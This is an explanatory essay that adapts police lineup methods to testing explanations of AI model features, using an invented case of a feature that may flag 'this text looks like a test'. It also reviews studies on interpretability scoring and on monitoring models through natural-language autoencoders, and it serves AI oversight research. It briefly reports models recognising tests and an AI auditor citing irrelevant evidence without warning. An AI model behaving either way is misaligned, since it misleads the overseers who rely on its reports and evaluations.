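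Police have the same difficulty when a suspect has a scar or tattoo. Training slides from NCJRS, the US Justice Department's reference service, advise officers to leave the suspect's photograph unaltered and choose or edit fillers to have a similar feature. In one case, a witness had described a cross-eyed man, so the investigator used image software to cross the fillers' eyes. An audit team should likewise add comparable detail to its fillers and leave the suspected explanation as first written. If the team can reword that explanation, it can adjust the claim after seeing how the test is likely to go.

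### How similar the fillers should be

Police choose fillers mainly by the witness's description or by resemblance to the suspect. Colloff, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing the selection of fillers in police lineups*, report that US police most often use resemblance, and that as many as a third of departments want fillers who look as much like the suspect as possible. The 2020 recommendations favour using both the description and the suspect's appearance.

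Too much resemblance makes the task impossible, since even a witness with a perfect memory could not pick the culprit out of a lineup of identical sextuplets. Colloff and colleagues use a simple model to show how the harm grows as resemblance increases toward that point. In the model, a face has 20 features, each with five possible settings. The witness remembers all 20 but mentions only five to the police. A guilty suspect matches the witness's memory on all 20. A filler chosen from the description matches on the five mentioned features and, by chance, on an average of three of the other 15, for a total of eight.

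The strength of a face's match in the witness's mind also varies randomly, with a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5. The average gap between the guilty suspect and a filler is therefore (20 − 8) / √20, or 2.68 standard deviations. Colloff and colleagues also calculate the gap for fillers who look more or less like the culprit. If the fillers share eight of the 15 unmentioned features, they match on 13 features in total and the gap shrinks to 1.57. If they share none, the gap grows to 3.35, and the witness will find the guilty suspect much easier to pick out.

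When the suspect is innocent, the model predicts that the fillers' resemblance to him doesn't affect how often witnesses identify him. Suppose the culprit has blue eyes, which the witness did not mention, and eyes come in five equally common colours. A filler who shares the suspect's eye colour has blue eyes only if the suspect does, a probability of 1/5. A filler with a different eye colour has blue eyes only if the suspect does not (4/5) and blue is drawn from the other four colours (1/4), which also gives 1/5, so both kinds of filler are equally likely to look like the culprit. Police should therefore choose fillers who fit the description but otherwise look unlike the suspect, because witnesses would then identify more guilty suspects and no more innocent ones.

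Colloff and colleagues tested this on 10,559 people, who watched a video of a man stealing a laptop and then saw six photographs. All the fillers fitted a description of the thief. Using fillers who looked least like the suspect, rather than most like him, raised correct identifications by about 10% and hardly changed false ones. In the first of three runs, 63% of witnesses picked the thief when the fillers were dissimilar, against 58% when they were moderately similar. About 5% picked the innocent suspect in each condition.

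In a second experiment with 9,173 people, the researchers chose fillers by their resemblance to the thief even when the suspect was innocent. Police could not do this, because they do not know what the culprit looks like. Dissimilar fillers now made the innocent suspect stand out as the person most like the thief. False identifications rose, and witnesses became worse at telling guilty suspects from innocent ones.

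Dissimilar fillers are therefore safe only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. In the first experiment, the innocent suspect was a man of average resemblance to the thief. Colloff and colleagues expect an innocent lookalike to be at greater risk among dissimilar fillers. They answer that anything that helps witnesses see the culprit clearly, such as better lighting, also increases this risk, and that nobody would dim the lights to protect a few lookalikes.

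That answer is less convincing for audits, where false explanations often resemble the true one. A team usually suspects an explanation because it seems to fit the evidence, so even if it is false, it is likely to fit better than the fillers. If the feature in the invented case really responds to neat formatting, an examiner may still choose "this text looks like a test" over five unrelated labels, because the tests are neatly formatted. A lineup can expose an examiner who is guessing or choosing carelessly, but it offers little protection against this kind of false explanation. To rule one out, the team has to think of the true explanation and test it as a rival.

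Making the fillers closer in meaning would not solve this problem, and it would create another. Unlike an innocent person who closely resembles the culprit, a sentence close enough in meaning to a true explanation is itself true. If the suspected explanation is true, "this text looks like an exam" and "this text looks like an evaluation" are nearly true as well, so choosing either would not be a clear mistake.

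An audit using the blended approach should choose fillers that are consistent with the earlier record and match the suspected explanation in form, but clearly differ from it in meaning. How much they differ may matter less than it does in a police lineup. In the 2023 experiment, dissimilar fillers had a much smaller advantage among witnesses who had seen the culprit for longer. An examiner who has the passages at hand is perhaps more like those witnesses, though findings about remembering faces may not apply to reading labels.

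### Separate lineups for rival explanations

The team in the invented case can't rule out two rival explanations, "this text asks for dangerous information" and "this text looks like a short story". The second is plausible because the tests describe made-up companies and events. If the team put both rivals in one lineup with the suspected explanation and three fillers, an examiner picking at random would choose an explanation the team can't rule out half the time instead of one time in six, and the team could report any of those three as a discovery.

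Each live explanation should therefore have its own lineup, where it serves as the suspected explanation among five fillers. The fillers should be new each time, because an examiner who saw the same five labels in every lineup would notice that only the sixth had changed. The team should also report every lineup it runs, because someone picking at random in three lineups has a 42% chance of choosing the suspected explanation at least once (1 − (5/6)³).

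The examiner may well choose the suspected explanation in two of the lineups. Both explanations could be partly true, or the passages may fit both, since most safety tests ask for something dangerous. The team then needs passages that fit only one explanation, such as harmless requests from safety tests and dangerous requests from ordinary users. Activity only on the harmless test requests favours "test", while activity only on the dangerous ordinary requests favours "dangerous information". Activity on both would suggest that the feature responds to both tests and dangerous information, or to something broader. The team can make this comparison without an examiner by reading the feature's activity directly.

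### Establishing that a filler is false

An explanation has no alibi, so the team has to check each filler against the model or its records.

The easiest source of fillers is the labels given to other features in the same autoencoder. These labels sound natural because they were written to describe real features. But a label for one feature may also be true of another. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) mentions a set of published labels in which 101 features share the explanation "plural nouns".

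A borrowed label therefore needs its own test. To use "this text looks like a complaint", for example, the team could collect 200 complaints from ordinary use and count how many activate the feature. The feature is active on about 4% of ordinary requests, so if only 3 of the 200 complaints activate it, the label is false for the purposes of the audit. If 60 do, the feature is related to complaints and the label is a rival. The team should set the cutoff before counting, or it may be tempted to keep a convenient filler that is partly true.

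Real passages are better for this check than passages written to fit the label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes eight features that never responded to new passages a model had written to match their labels, even though those labels had scored above 0.9 on an automated test. Three of the eight may have failed to respond because the new passages began immediately with the text that was supposed to activate the feature. A team that checked only written passages like these could call a true label false.

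Existing records can sometimes show that an explanation is false without an experiment. In the first section's example, a chatbot gave the wrong date for a treaty, and the auditor suspects a few web pages in the training set. A good filler would be a similar page, with the same wrong date, that the developer's records show was left out of training. An excluded page may still have reached the model through a copy on another website, so the auditor should search the training set for the page's text as well as its address. An auditor can also create a filler by changing one detail of a true statement. If the log shows that the chat model refused after the user's first message, an explanation that depends on something in the second message must be false.

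The surest way to know that a filler explanation is false is to build a model in which it is false by design, for example by training the model to refuse whenever a request contains a certain code word. The team then knows that the filler is false for the model it built, but not for the one it wants to audit. A later section covers such planted models.

### Scoring methods that already use false examples

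Researchers who label thousands of features already test the labels against examples known to be wrong, but these examples are usually passages rather than other labels.

*Group-SAE* (2024), a paper on training sparse autoencoders with less compute, describes the two most common ways to score a feature's label. One language model writes the label after reading passages that activate the feature and others chosen at random. A second model scores it. In *detection* scoring, the scorer reads the label and a set of passages and judges which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, some of the words or word fragments in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked ones fit the label. In the paper's experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash did both jobs, so the scorer may have made the same mistakes as the labeller.

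These methods share one important property with a lineup. When the scorer marks an inactive passage as fitting the label, either the scorer or the label must be wrong. But the label has no competitors, so the test of the label itself is a showup. If the inactive passages are random web text, a vague label may pass. In the invented case, "this text is a request to a chatbot" would separate the active passages from random text very well, but the team would learn almost nothing from it.

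Some methods make the wrong passages harder to spot. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) introduces *intruder detection*, in which a language model sees five passages. Four activate the feature, and the model has to find the fifth, which activates other features but not this one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The model sees no label, so a preferred explanation can't influence its choice. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to a model of protein structure. The judge's prompt includes the fact that four examples share a pattern, but not what the pattern is.

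Intruder detection can show that a feature responds to something consistent, but not that the team has named it correctly. In the invented case, a high score would fit "test", "dangerous information" and "neat formatting" equally well. The protein prompt also has no "none" option, so the judge will pick an intruder even when the feature has no pattern. Such guessing would be detectable only from the judge's success rate over many trials.

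*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes *discrimination scoring*, which takes its comparison passages from the features most easily confused with the one being tested. It identifies these features by dividing the number of texts that activate both features by the number that activate at least one. A judge reads the label with pairs of passages, one from the tested feature and one from a similar feature. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge decides the label fits the tested feature's passage better. The label "plural nouns" might score well against random text but badly here, because many of the similar features also respond to plural nouns.

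This is most like a lineup with plausible fillers, and it has the same risk that the alternatives will be too similar. If two features respond to almost the same texts, even a correct label will fail to separate them, and its low score will be due more to the choice of comparison than to any fault in the label.

The way researchers prepare the passages can also undermine a score. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 features, taken from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects features and their labels. Chen reconstructed the marks and found that inactive passages had 3.6 on average and active ones 1.9, because the software used a different rule for each. A simple program that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, while the language models that had read the labels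 were right 83.8% of the time.

The program had one aid, the number of marks on the inactive passages, but a version without it still scored 90.2% on 500 new features, compared with 84.4% for the language models. Chen found that a high score on these passages is weak evidence about the label, because a program could score higher without reading the label. Chen found no sign that the language models had relied on the number of marks, and does not conclude that published comparisons between features are wrong.

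Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence for a label only if it beats every rule of this kind and a label taken from another feature does not. In one test of 49 features, Chen used passages without the telltale cues and asked a commercial model, Jev, to predict from the label how active the feature would be on each word. The correlation between the predictions and the feature's real activity averaged 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels shuffled between features. The shuffled label works as a filler that the scorer is given on its own. The difference shows that the real labels contain some information, but a random label is easy to beat, as random guessing was in the experiments with untrained networks.

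To test a suspected explanation directly, the team has to reverse these methods, keeping the passages the same and comparing rival labels for them. The next section covers a study that did this with descriptions from natural-language autoencoders, which put a model's internal activity into words.

### A lineup for the invented case

The team now has a recorded reason to suspect that the feature represents "this text looks like a test". It keeps that wording but looks for five other kinds of text to put in place of "a test". A paragraph-long request in English can resemble a complaint or an advert whatever its topic, so these labels are consistent with the team's earlier record.

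The label "this text contains a numbered list" in the first draft is a bad filler, even though the team's earlier check showed it to be false. The other labels call for a judgment about the whole passage, but an examiner only has to look for a list to check this one, and can reject it as soon as an active passage turns up without one.

The team rewords the filler as "this text looks like a manual", which keeps the idea of numbered steps but matches the form of the other labels. The new label is a different claim, so the earlier check doesn't apply to it. The team collects 200 ordinary requests that look like manuals and finds the feature active on four.

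| Candidate | Role | Ordinary requests of this kind that activate the feature |
|---|---|---|
| This text looks like a test | Suspected explanation | Not applicable |
| This text looks like a complaint | Filler, borrowed from another feature | 3 of 200 |
| This text looks like an advert | Filler, borrowed from another feature | 5 of 200 |
| This text looks like a news report | Filler, borrowed from another feature | 2 of 200 |
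| This text looks like a letter | Filler, borrowed from another feature | 6 of 200 |
| This text looks like a manual | Filler, repaired | 4 of 200 |

For each of the five fillers, the feature activates no more often than its usual rate of about 4% on ordinary requests. The examiner receives the six labels and a set of new passages, some of which activate the feature, and may answer that no label fits. The two rivals, "this text asks for dangerous information" and "this text looks like a short story", go into separate lineups with different fillers.

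This lineup does not test whether the feature makes the model refuse, because that requires intervening on the model. It may also have a weakness its designers can't see, since an examiner who knows that AI developers worry about models recognising tests might choose the first label without reading any of the passages.

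## Checking whether the lineup gives the answer away

The team can show the six labels to people who have seen none of the evidence and count how often they choose each one. This tests whether an examiner could pick "this text looks like a test" without reading any passages. Psychologists have tested police lineups this way since 1973.

### Witnesses who saw nothing

A *mock witness* did not see the crime but is shown the lineup and, usually, the real witness's description of the culprit. The researcher asks the mock witness which person the police suspect. Someone with no memory of the culprit can only guess, so each member of a fair six-person lineup should get about a sixth of the choices. If the suspect gets far more than a sixth, something in the lineup makes him stand out, and a real witness who picks him may have noticed the same thing.

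Malpass, Tredoux and McQuiston-Surrett, in *Lineup Construction and Lineup Fairness*, trace the test to a Canadian court case. The witness could say only that the culprit was attractive, yet she identified the suspect in a lineup of twelve. Two psychologists, Doob and Kirshenbaum, asked 20 people to rate the twelve for attractiveness, and the suspect scored well above the others. They then showed a photograph of the lineup to mock witnesses who knew only the description. Of the 22 who made a choice, 14 picked the suspect, compared with the two or so expected from random guessing.

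Malpass and colleagues compare a lineup like this to a multiple-choice question whose wrong answers are so obviously wrong that a student can get it right without knowing the subject. They recommend running the test first with no description and then with one. If people can find the suspect with no description, he stands out in the photographs, perhaps because he looks like a stereotypical criminal. If people can find him only with the description, the fillers don't fit it well enough.

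In an audit, a mock examiner reads the labels and the team's earlier record of the feature, but none of the passages.

### Proportion score and effective size

The *proportion score* is the share of mock witnesses who choose the suspect. In a fair six-person lineup it is about 17%.

*Effective size* estimates how many members of the lineup are plausible choices. It equals 1 divided by the sum of the members' squared shares of the choices. If six members each draw a sixth of the choices, the squares add up to 1/6 and the effective size is 6. It falls to 1 if everyone picks the same member.

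Suppose the suspect draws 50% of the choices and each of the five fillers draws 10%. The squared shares are 0.25 for the suspect and 0.01 for each filler, which sum to 0.30, so the effective size is 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. The choices are as concentrated as they would be in a lineup of three or four equally plausible people. But an innocent suspect is at greater risk than he would be in such a lineup, because half the witnesses who guess will pick him.

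Each measure misses faults that the other detects. Malpass and colleagues describe a six-person lineup in which the suspect and two of the fillers each draw 31% of the choices. The proportion score is nearly twice what it should be, but the suspect doesn't stand out from those two fillers. The effective size of 3.4 reveals the actual fault, which is that almost nobody finds the other three fillers plausible. If the suspect drew 17% and a single filler drew all the rest, the proportion score would be perfect, but the effective size would be only 1.4.

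A small sample can make a fair lineup look biased. If 7 of 20 mock witnesses pick the suspect from a five-person lineup, the proportion score is 35% instead of the expected 20%. But a fair lineup would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of bias.

### How often police lineups fail

Steblay and Wells collected mock-witness results for 365 real lineups, sampled from 1,548 in eight US cities. They counted a lineup as biased toward the suspect if more than 24% of mock witnesses picked him, and as biased away from him if fewer than 10% did. By this standard, 41% of the lineups were biased toward the suspect, 20% were biased away from him, and 39% were fair.

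The share of lineups biased toward the suspect ranged from about a third to 68% across jurisdictions. It was highest in Chicago, where police used live lineups, mostly of five people, and may have struggled to find enough people who looked like the suspect. Police in all these places knew that researchers were collecting their lineups, and many were trained to build them, so their failures are more likely due to the difficulty of the task than to carelessness.

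An average score can hide biased lineups. In the largest group, 190 lineups from four cities, the mean proportion score was 21%, which was not significantly different from 17%, but individual scores ranged from 0% to 79%. As Steblay and Wells point out, a lineup that steers witnesses away from one suspect does not protect a suspect in another case. An audit team that runs thousands of lineups should therefore report how many fail the test as well as the average score.

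The researchers also had the real witnesses' decisions in these 190 cases. Overall, the mock-witness scores did not predict whether a real witness chose the suspect, a filler or nobody. But the scores were related to the choices of witnesses who saw all the photographs at once. Of the 39 who picked the suspect, 18 (46%) had seen a lineup biased toward him, compared with 9 of the 38 (24%) who picked the suspect after seeing the photographs one at a time. The numbers are small, and nobody knows which suspects were guilty.

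Real witnesses, unlike mock witnesses, have some memory of the culprit. Only 16 of the 190 real witnesses chose the filler whom mock witnesses favoured most. A mock-witness test can therefore reveal a fault in a lineup, but it can't predict how someone with real evidence will choose.

An unfair lineup can also pass the test if the mock witnesses are told too little about the culprit. Steblay and Wells studied 19 lineups for which the police had recorded only two to four details about the culprit, such as race and height. Mock witnesses chose the suspect 11% of the time with these descriptions and 43% of the time with fuller ones. The increase is partly artificial, because the people who wrote the fuller descriptions were looking at the suspect's photograph. But a real witness may well remember that the culprit was young and not think to mention it, and the test would then miss the unfairness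 of a lineup with only one young man in it.

Mock examiners in an audit should therefore know everything the real examiner will know, except the passages. If the real examiner will hear that the feature may affect refusals, the mock examiners should hear it too.

### A lineup test for explanations of internal activity

Mock witnesses choose with no evidence, and an AI examiner might behave differently when it has something to read. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, solved this problem by giving examiners evidence from the wrong case.

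A natural-language autoencoder puts a model's internal activity into words. It consists of two language models trained together. The first takes the list of numbers that a chat model has computed at a single point in a text and writes a short explanation in English. The second tries to rebuild the numbers from the explanation alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding them accurately, and developers usually judge the tool by the same measure.

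Denamganaï proves that this measure can't guarantee that a reader will learn anything true. Suppose the first model swapped the words "recipe" and "contract" in its explanations, and the second model swapped them back. The rebuilt numbers would be just as accurate, but the explanations would mislead human readers. Training also doesn't require an explanation to rule out a false account of what the model was doing.

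To test what a reader can learn, Denamganaï built lineups from about 100 real conversations between users and chatbots. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, wrote four true accounts of each conversation in a sentence or two, covering the topic, the kind of exchange, what the user did and what the assistant did. The same model then edited each account to make up to eight fillers for each of two lineups, changing one claim per filler in the first and two in the second. For example, a "reality-shifting adventure" became a "time-traveling adventure". Denamganaï calls the edited accounts rivals, but they serve the same purpose as fillers in a police lineup, because the transcript shows that they are false.

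A judge model read the transcript and rejected 66 of the 400 supposedly true accounts. A filler passed only if none of the words it introduced appeared in the transcript and the judge preferred the true account when shown the pair in both orders. Denamganaï used pairs because the judge was unreliable with single accounts. Depending on how the question was worded, it either rejected true accounts or accepted plainly false ones. The judge also tended to prefer whichever account came first. When it compared two true accounts, it chose the same one in both orders only 28% of the time.

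Fillers that passed every check were hard to produce. More than half the lineups had fewer than eight, and 76 of the 668 had none.

### The shuffled-evidence floor

The main examiner was another language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It read a lineup together with either the transcript or the autoencoder's explanation, and named the account it judged that evidence to support. The examiner's score is the share of fillers that the true account beats, with a tie counting as half. If the examiner names the true account, it scores 1. If it names one of eight fillers, the true account loses to that filler and ties with the other seven, so the score is 0.44. Guessing averages 0.50 however many fillers there are.

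For the *shuffled-evidence floor*, Denamganaï kept each lineup the same but gave the examiner a transcript or explanation from a different conversation. This evidence can't help identify the true account, so an average above 0.50 means the lineup itself contains clues. The floor was 0.60 for transcripts and 0.56 for explanations. One possible reason is that an original sentence reads a little more naturally than an edited one.

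The *gain* measures what the right evidence adds:

gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The gain is 0 if the right evidence helps no more than the wrong evidence, and 1 if the examiner becomes perfect. With explanations, the examiner scored 0.615 and the floor was 0.563, so the gain was 0.052 out of a possible 0.437, or 12%. Measured from 0.50 instead, the gain would be 23%, but more than half of it would have come from the lineup.

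Denamganaï also replaced each true account with a paraphrase and left the fillers alone, in case the examiner was relying on its original wording. These are the results for 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, one of the two chat models in the study:

| Evidence | True account | Floor | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Original wording | 0.603 | 0.999 | 99.7% |
| Transcript | Paraphrase | 0.575 | 0.965 | 91.8% |
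| Explanation | Original wording | 0.563 | 0.615 | 12.0% |
| Explanation | Paraphrase | 0.533 | 0.591 | 12.5% |

The score with transcripts was near-perfect partly because the judge that filtered the fillers had read the same transcripts. Explanations of the other chat model, Gemma-3-12B, were more useful, with a gain of about 25%, but reading the transcript gave a far larger gain.

The examiner's low scores did not come from ignoring the explanations. When Denamganaï added an invented word, "zorblax", to both the true account and the explanation, the examiner's score rose to 0.976.

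Comparing a high score with its floor can also show that the score means little. One of the other examiners compared accounts with explanations numerically, using the half of Gemma's autoencoder that turns text back into numbers. It scored 0.721 on the paraphrased accounts, the best result of any examiner that didn't read the transcript. But its floor was 0.699, so nearly all of that score came from differences between the paraphrases and the fillers. The remaining gain of 7% was not statistically significant.

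### Recognising a conversation and rejecting a falsehood

In a second kind of lineup, the fillers were true accounts of other conversations, so the examiner only had to recognise which conversation the explanation came from. It scored 0.857, a gain of 73%. Its gain was only 12% when it had the same explanations but had to reject a false account of the right conversation.

The explanations evidently convey the gist of a conversation but lose most of the detail. A developer who tested them only against accounts of other conversations would conclude that they work well. Detail matters in the invented case because, for a label such as "this text looks like a test", the team wants to know whether the feature responds to tests or to something that often accompanies them. The team's fillers differ too clearly in meaning to settle that question, so the team has separate comparisons for the rival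 explanations.

Denamganaï tested only two chat models, each with one autoencoder. The accounts also concerned facts that anyone could check in the transcript without an interpretability tool. But if a tool often fails to distinguish true from false on such facts, we have little reason to trust it on claims that nobody can check.

### A shortcut that the floor misses

Denamganaï's other experiment tested an attribution, namely that a hint in the prompt caused the chat model's answer. The model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was D. If it chose D only with the hint, the hint had caused the answer. For comparison, Denamganaï also used hints that pointed to the answer the model already gave without a hint. Each lineup contained two accounts, one that the hint caused the answer and one that the answer was the model's own.

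Hints that changed the model's answer always pointed to a wrong option, while hints that agreed with the model usually pointed to the right one. An examiner who knew the subject and blamed the hint whenever it was wrong would score 0.82 on one of the two question sets without learning anything about the model. Shuffling the evidence to set a floor doesn't expose this design flaw, because it also replaces the question, so the examiner can no longer tell whether the hint is wrong.

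Denamganaï corrected the flaw by scoring only cases in which the hint was wrong and giving equal weight to the two possible causes. The shortcut then scored exactly 0.50. On these cases, no examiner that read explanations gained more than 8% for either chat model. None of the explanations mentioned a hint.

Yet the models' internal numbers contained information about the cause that the explanations had left out. A simple classifier trained on those numbers distinguished the two kinds of case with scores of 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen on the two question sets, and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma.

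An audit needs to shuffle the evidence to show what the lineup gives away, and to balance the cases so that no other fact predicts the answer. In the invented case, if every active passage came from a safety test and every inactive one from ordinary use, any difference between the two sources could lead an examiner to the favoured label. The team should therefore include some safety tests on which the feature is inactive and some ordinary requests on which it is active.

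### Reports that cite the wrong evidence

Shuffled evidence can also show whether an auditor's report depends on the evidence it cites. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) used a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, as the auditor and had it write 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies, across ten conditions. The auditor always received the passage. Depending on the condition, it also received notes on the text, evidence about the internal activity of another model reading the passage, both, or neither. In one condition, the internal evidence came from a different passage.

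The auditor cited an average of 10.13 items per report when given internal evidence from the right passage and 9.65 when the evidence came from the wrong one. Its instructions were to cite only items that directly supported a finding, but it cited about 96% of the available sparse-autoencoder labels when they belonged to another passage, compared with 93% when they belonged to the right one. Readers therefore can't judge from the number of citations whether a report's evidence is relevant.

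Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5 for correctness and for misuse of evidence. Of the 60 reports with the wrong evidence, 39 scored at least 4 on both. These reports were mostly right about the policy because the auditor could read the passage, but their citations were irrelevant. Only 3 of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak. Reviewers who checked only the conclusions would have accepted most of them.

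The high misuse scores are unsurprising because any use of another passage's evidence counts as misuse. The unchanged citation rate and the missing warnings are more informative. Yoo used one small model as the auditor and did not test whether human auditors would make the same mistake, so the rates may not apply to stronger models or to people.

The team running an audit lineup should therefore record the examiner's reasons as well as its choice. An examiner that gives equally confident reasons for passages from the wrong feature is not basing its answer on the passages, even if that answer is right.

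### Answers that come from names

An examiner may already know the answer from the name of the thing under study. In *Identity or Evidence?*, Brilli and Georgila (2026) tested for this in biology by replacing names with meaningless codes and leaving the rest of the evidence unchanged. They used Claude Opus 5 for the main tests.

The effect of hiding the names depended on how much evidence the question contained. On 147 questions that offered little more than a name and a list of candidate genes, accuracy fell from 74% to 8%, about chance. On 21 questions that included the relevant genetic sequences, hiding the names made no detectable difference.

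In another experiment, Brilli and Georgila found that a model relied more on the names of genes, drugs and so on when it had less evidence. They took 96 questions, each with a passage from a scientific paper, and deleted more and more of the passage's words while keeping the names. With the whole passage, the model was right 99% of the time, with or without names. With all the other words deleted, it was right 53% of the time with names and 40% without.

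For 286 pairs of genes and diseases, the model had to predict whether a drug programme would advance beyond the second phase of clinical trials. It was right 78% of the time when given the gene and disease names and a file of genetic evidence, 84% with only the names, and 53% with only the file, which is about the same as always giving the more common answer.

Brilli and Georgila suspected that the model had memorized the outcomes. They removed the file and asked the model what the record contained, allowing "don't know" as an answer. It gave an answer for 238 pairs and was right on 84% of them, and its answers almost always matched its predictions. It also estimated fairly accurately how many drug programmes the database listed for each pair, which nobody could work out from biology.

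This is good evidence that the model had access to the recorded outcomes, but it doesn't prove that any particular prediction came from memory. Replacing names with codes also removes useful information, because a researcher who knows which gene is involved can reason about what it does. The drop from 78% to 53% therefore overstates how much memory contributed, by an unknown amount.

Shuffling the evidence is better than deleting it, because deletion also shortens the prompt and changes its format. However, shuffling works only if the original evidence was informative. Brilli and Georgila found that the genetic data in their files had little predictive value, so they learned little from swapping the files. They recommend a positive control, in which the experimenter adds a clearly decisive piece of evidence and checks that the answer matches it. Denamganaï used "zorblax" for the same purpose.

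An examiner may also recognise a feature by its name. If the team in the invented case used a public autoencoder, its examiner may have seen the feature's published label during training. The team should remove the feature's number and the chat model's name from the materials. It can also give the examiner only those two details and ask what the feature represents. If the examiner answers "tests", the team should not use it with those details visible, and should report that the examiner might recognise the feature even without them.

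### Testing and rebuilding the invented lineup

The team recruits 60 people who know about AI but not about this project. They read the six labels in random order, along with the team's earlier record of the feature. The team also tells them that the feature may affect refusals, because the real examiner will know that. They see no passages and must choose the label they think the team suspects. They can't answer "none", because that option could hide a label that stands out.

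In a fair lineup, about ten people would choose each label. Here, 27 choose "test", for a proportion score of 45%, and the effective size is 3.7. Several people say afterwards that nobody would investigate whether refusals depend on a text looking like an advert.

The fillers are false, natural and similar in form, but a developer would not expect them to affect refusals. The team leaves the suspected explanation unchanged, keeps "complaint", which drew the most choices of the five fillers, and replaces the other four with more plausible ones. As before, it checks each new label on 200 ordinary requests and finds that the feature is no more active on them than usual. It then recruits another 60 people.

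| First lineup: "This text looks like a..." | Choices | Rebuilt lineup: "This text looks like a..." | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| test | 27 | test | 13 |
| complaint | 12 | complaint | 9 |
| news report | 6 | scam | 12 |
| letter | 6 | threat | 11 |
| advert (with "an") | 5 | leak | 8 |
| manual | 4 | confession | 7 |
| **Effective size** | **3.7** | **Effective size** | **5.7** |

The suspected explanation now gets 22% of the choices. A fair lineup would produce a result at least that high about one time in five, so the team has no good reason to reject the new version.

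The team then tests the language model that will serve as the real examiner. The team runs the lineup 100 times, now allowing "none" as an answer and using passages from a different feature each time. None of the six labels should apply to these features, because otherwise "test" might be a correct choice. The examiner picks "test" 4 times, a filler 18 times and "none" 78 times. It picks "test" about as often as the average filler, so it shows no sign of favouring that label when the passages don't support it.

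When the team runs the real lineup, it should compare how often the examiner picks "test" with this 4%. It can't calculate Denamganaï's gain from the real lineup, because that requires knowing which account is true. The team would need practice lineups with known answers to calculate it.

A workable rule for 60 mock examiners and six labels is to rebuild the lineup if 16 or more choose the suspected explanation, if 4 or fewer do, or if the effective size is below 5. In a fair lineup, each of these results would occur by chance only about 2% to 4% of the time. The lower limit matters because a lineup that steers people away from the suspected explanation may make an examiner miss it when it is true. The team should also rebuild if the real examiner, given shuffled passages, picks the suspected explanation clearly more often than the average filler.

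When the team rebuilds the lineup, it should change only the fillers, and each new version needs new mock examiners. The team must finish rebuilding before the real examiner sees any passages from the feature, or it could keep adjusting the lineup until the examiner gave the answer it wanted. It should also report how many versions it tried, since a biased lineup may eventually pass by luck. If mock examiners still pick "test" when the fillers are plausible, they probably know too much about what AI developers worry about, and the team should look for examiners who know less.

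## Keeping examiners from knowing the expected answer

Mock examiners can no longer easily tell which label the team suspects, but the people running the lineup still know. *Blinding* means keeping the expected answer from anyone who might pass it to the examiner or let it sway their own work. Each person should still get the facts their job requires.

### Who could give the answer away

Five participants in an AI audit could leak the expected answer or absorb it.

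- The person who proposed the explanation already knows it, so the team can only limit what this person does next. The proposer records the wording and the reasons, then stays away from the new passages and the examiners until all the answers are in.
- Whoever prepares the evidence needs the feature's activity on each passage and a rule for choosing passages, but not the suspected label. A preparer who knew the label might pick the most test-like passages without meaning to.
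- The examiner needs the passages, marks showing where the feature is active, the candidate labels and permission to answer "none". The examiner doesn't need to know which label the team suspects, who proposed it or what earlier tests found.
- The second reader, who checks the examiner's work, needs the same materials but should not see the first answer.
- An AI judge can pick up the answer from its prompt or from any file or tool it can open, so the team has to check all of these.

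The team also has to decide who interprets vague answers. If an examiner writes "some kind of evaluation", a colleague who hopes for "test" will probably count that as a match. Requiring the examiner to choose a lettered option avoids the problem.

### Double-blind lineups

In a *double-blind* lineup, neither the witness nor the officer running it knows which person is the suspect. The Third Circuit Task Force on Eyewitness Identifications, a group of judges, lawyers, police officers and academics convened by a US federal appeals court, reviewed the case for this in its *2019 Report*. The report compares such a lineup to a drug trial in which neither patients nor staff know who is taking the real drug. The aim is to prevent the *expectancy effect*, in which experimenters tend to get the results they expect because their expectations affect how they behave and read the data.

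An officer who knows which person is the suspect can reveal this with a glance or a change of expression. The Task Force quotes a 2017 review by Kovera and Evelo, who concluded that informed officers make witnesses more likely to choose the suspect. These officers mainly influence witnesses who would otherwise not have chosen him.

Hints do more harm when the suspect is innocent, because more witnesses would not have picked the suspect without one. Suppose that without hints, 50% of witnesses pick a guilty suspect and 5% pick an innocent one, and that a hint persuades one in ten of the rest. Picks of the guilty suspect rise to 55%, and picks of the innocent one rise to 14.5%. Witnesses were ten times as likely to pick a guilty suspect as an innocent one, and are now less than four times as likely. The extra correct picks also add no evidence, because they come from the officer's belief rather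 than the witness's memory.

Officers who know who the suspect is can also inflate a witness's confidence by praising the choice, as in the experiment described in the first section. The Task Force cites a later experiment by Charman and Wells in which positive feedback had the same effect. An officer who doesn't know who the suspect is can't give such informed feedback.

Two members of the Task Force agreed that double-blind lineups are prudent but disputed the science behind them. They cited a 2018 article by Clark and colleagues, who saw "at best weak evidence" that blinding makes identifications more diagnostic. The majority replied that decades of research show that expectations bias judgment and that people inadvertently communicate their expectations to others. The size of the benefit in real lineups is in dispute. But an audit team can often blind its examiner by changing a prompt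 or a script, so even a modest benefit would justify the effort.

The Task Force recommends the *folder shuffle* for small police departments, where every officer may know the suspect. The officer puts each photograph in its own folder, shuffles the folders and hands them to the witness, who alone sees which face is in which folder. An audit team can do much the same with a script that shuffles the labels, gives each a letter and saves the key in a file that nobody opens until the examiner has answered.

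Using a script prevents facial expressions from revealing the expected answer, but the person running it can still steer the result by asking the examiner "Are you sure?" only after unwelcome answers, or by rewording the prompt after a disappointing run. The team should fix the wording and the number of runs in advance. It should also choose an operator who doesn't know the suspected label and so can't tell which answers are unwelcome.

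### Case managers

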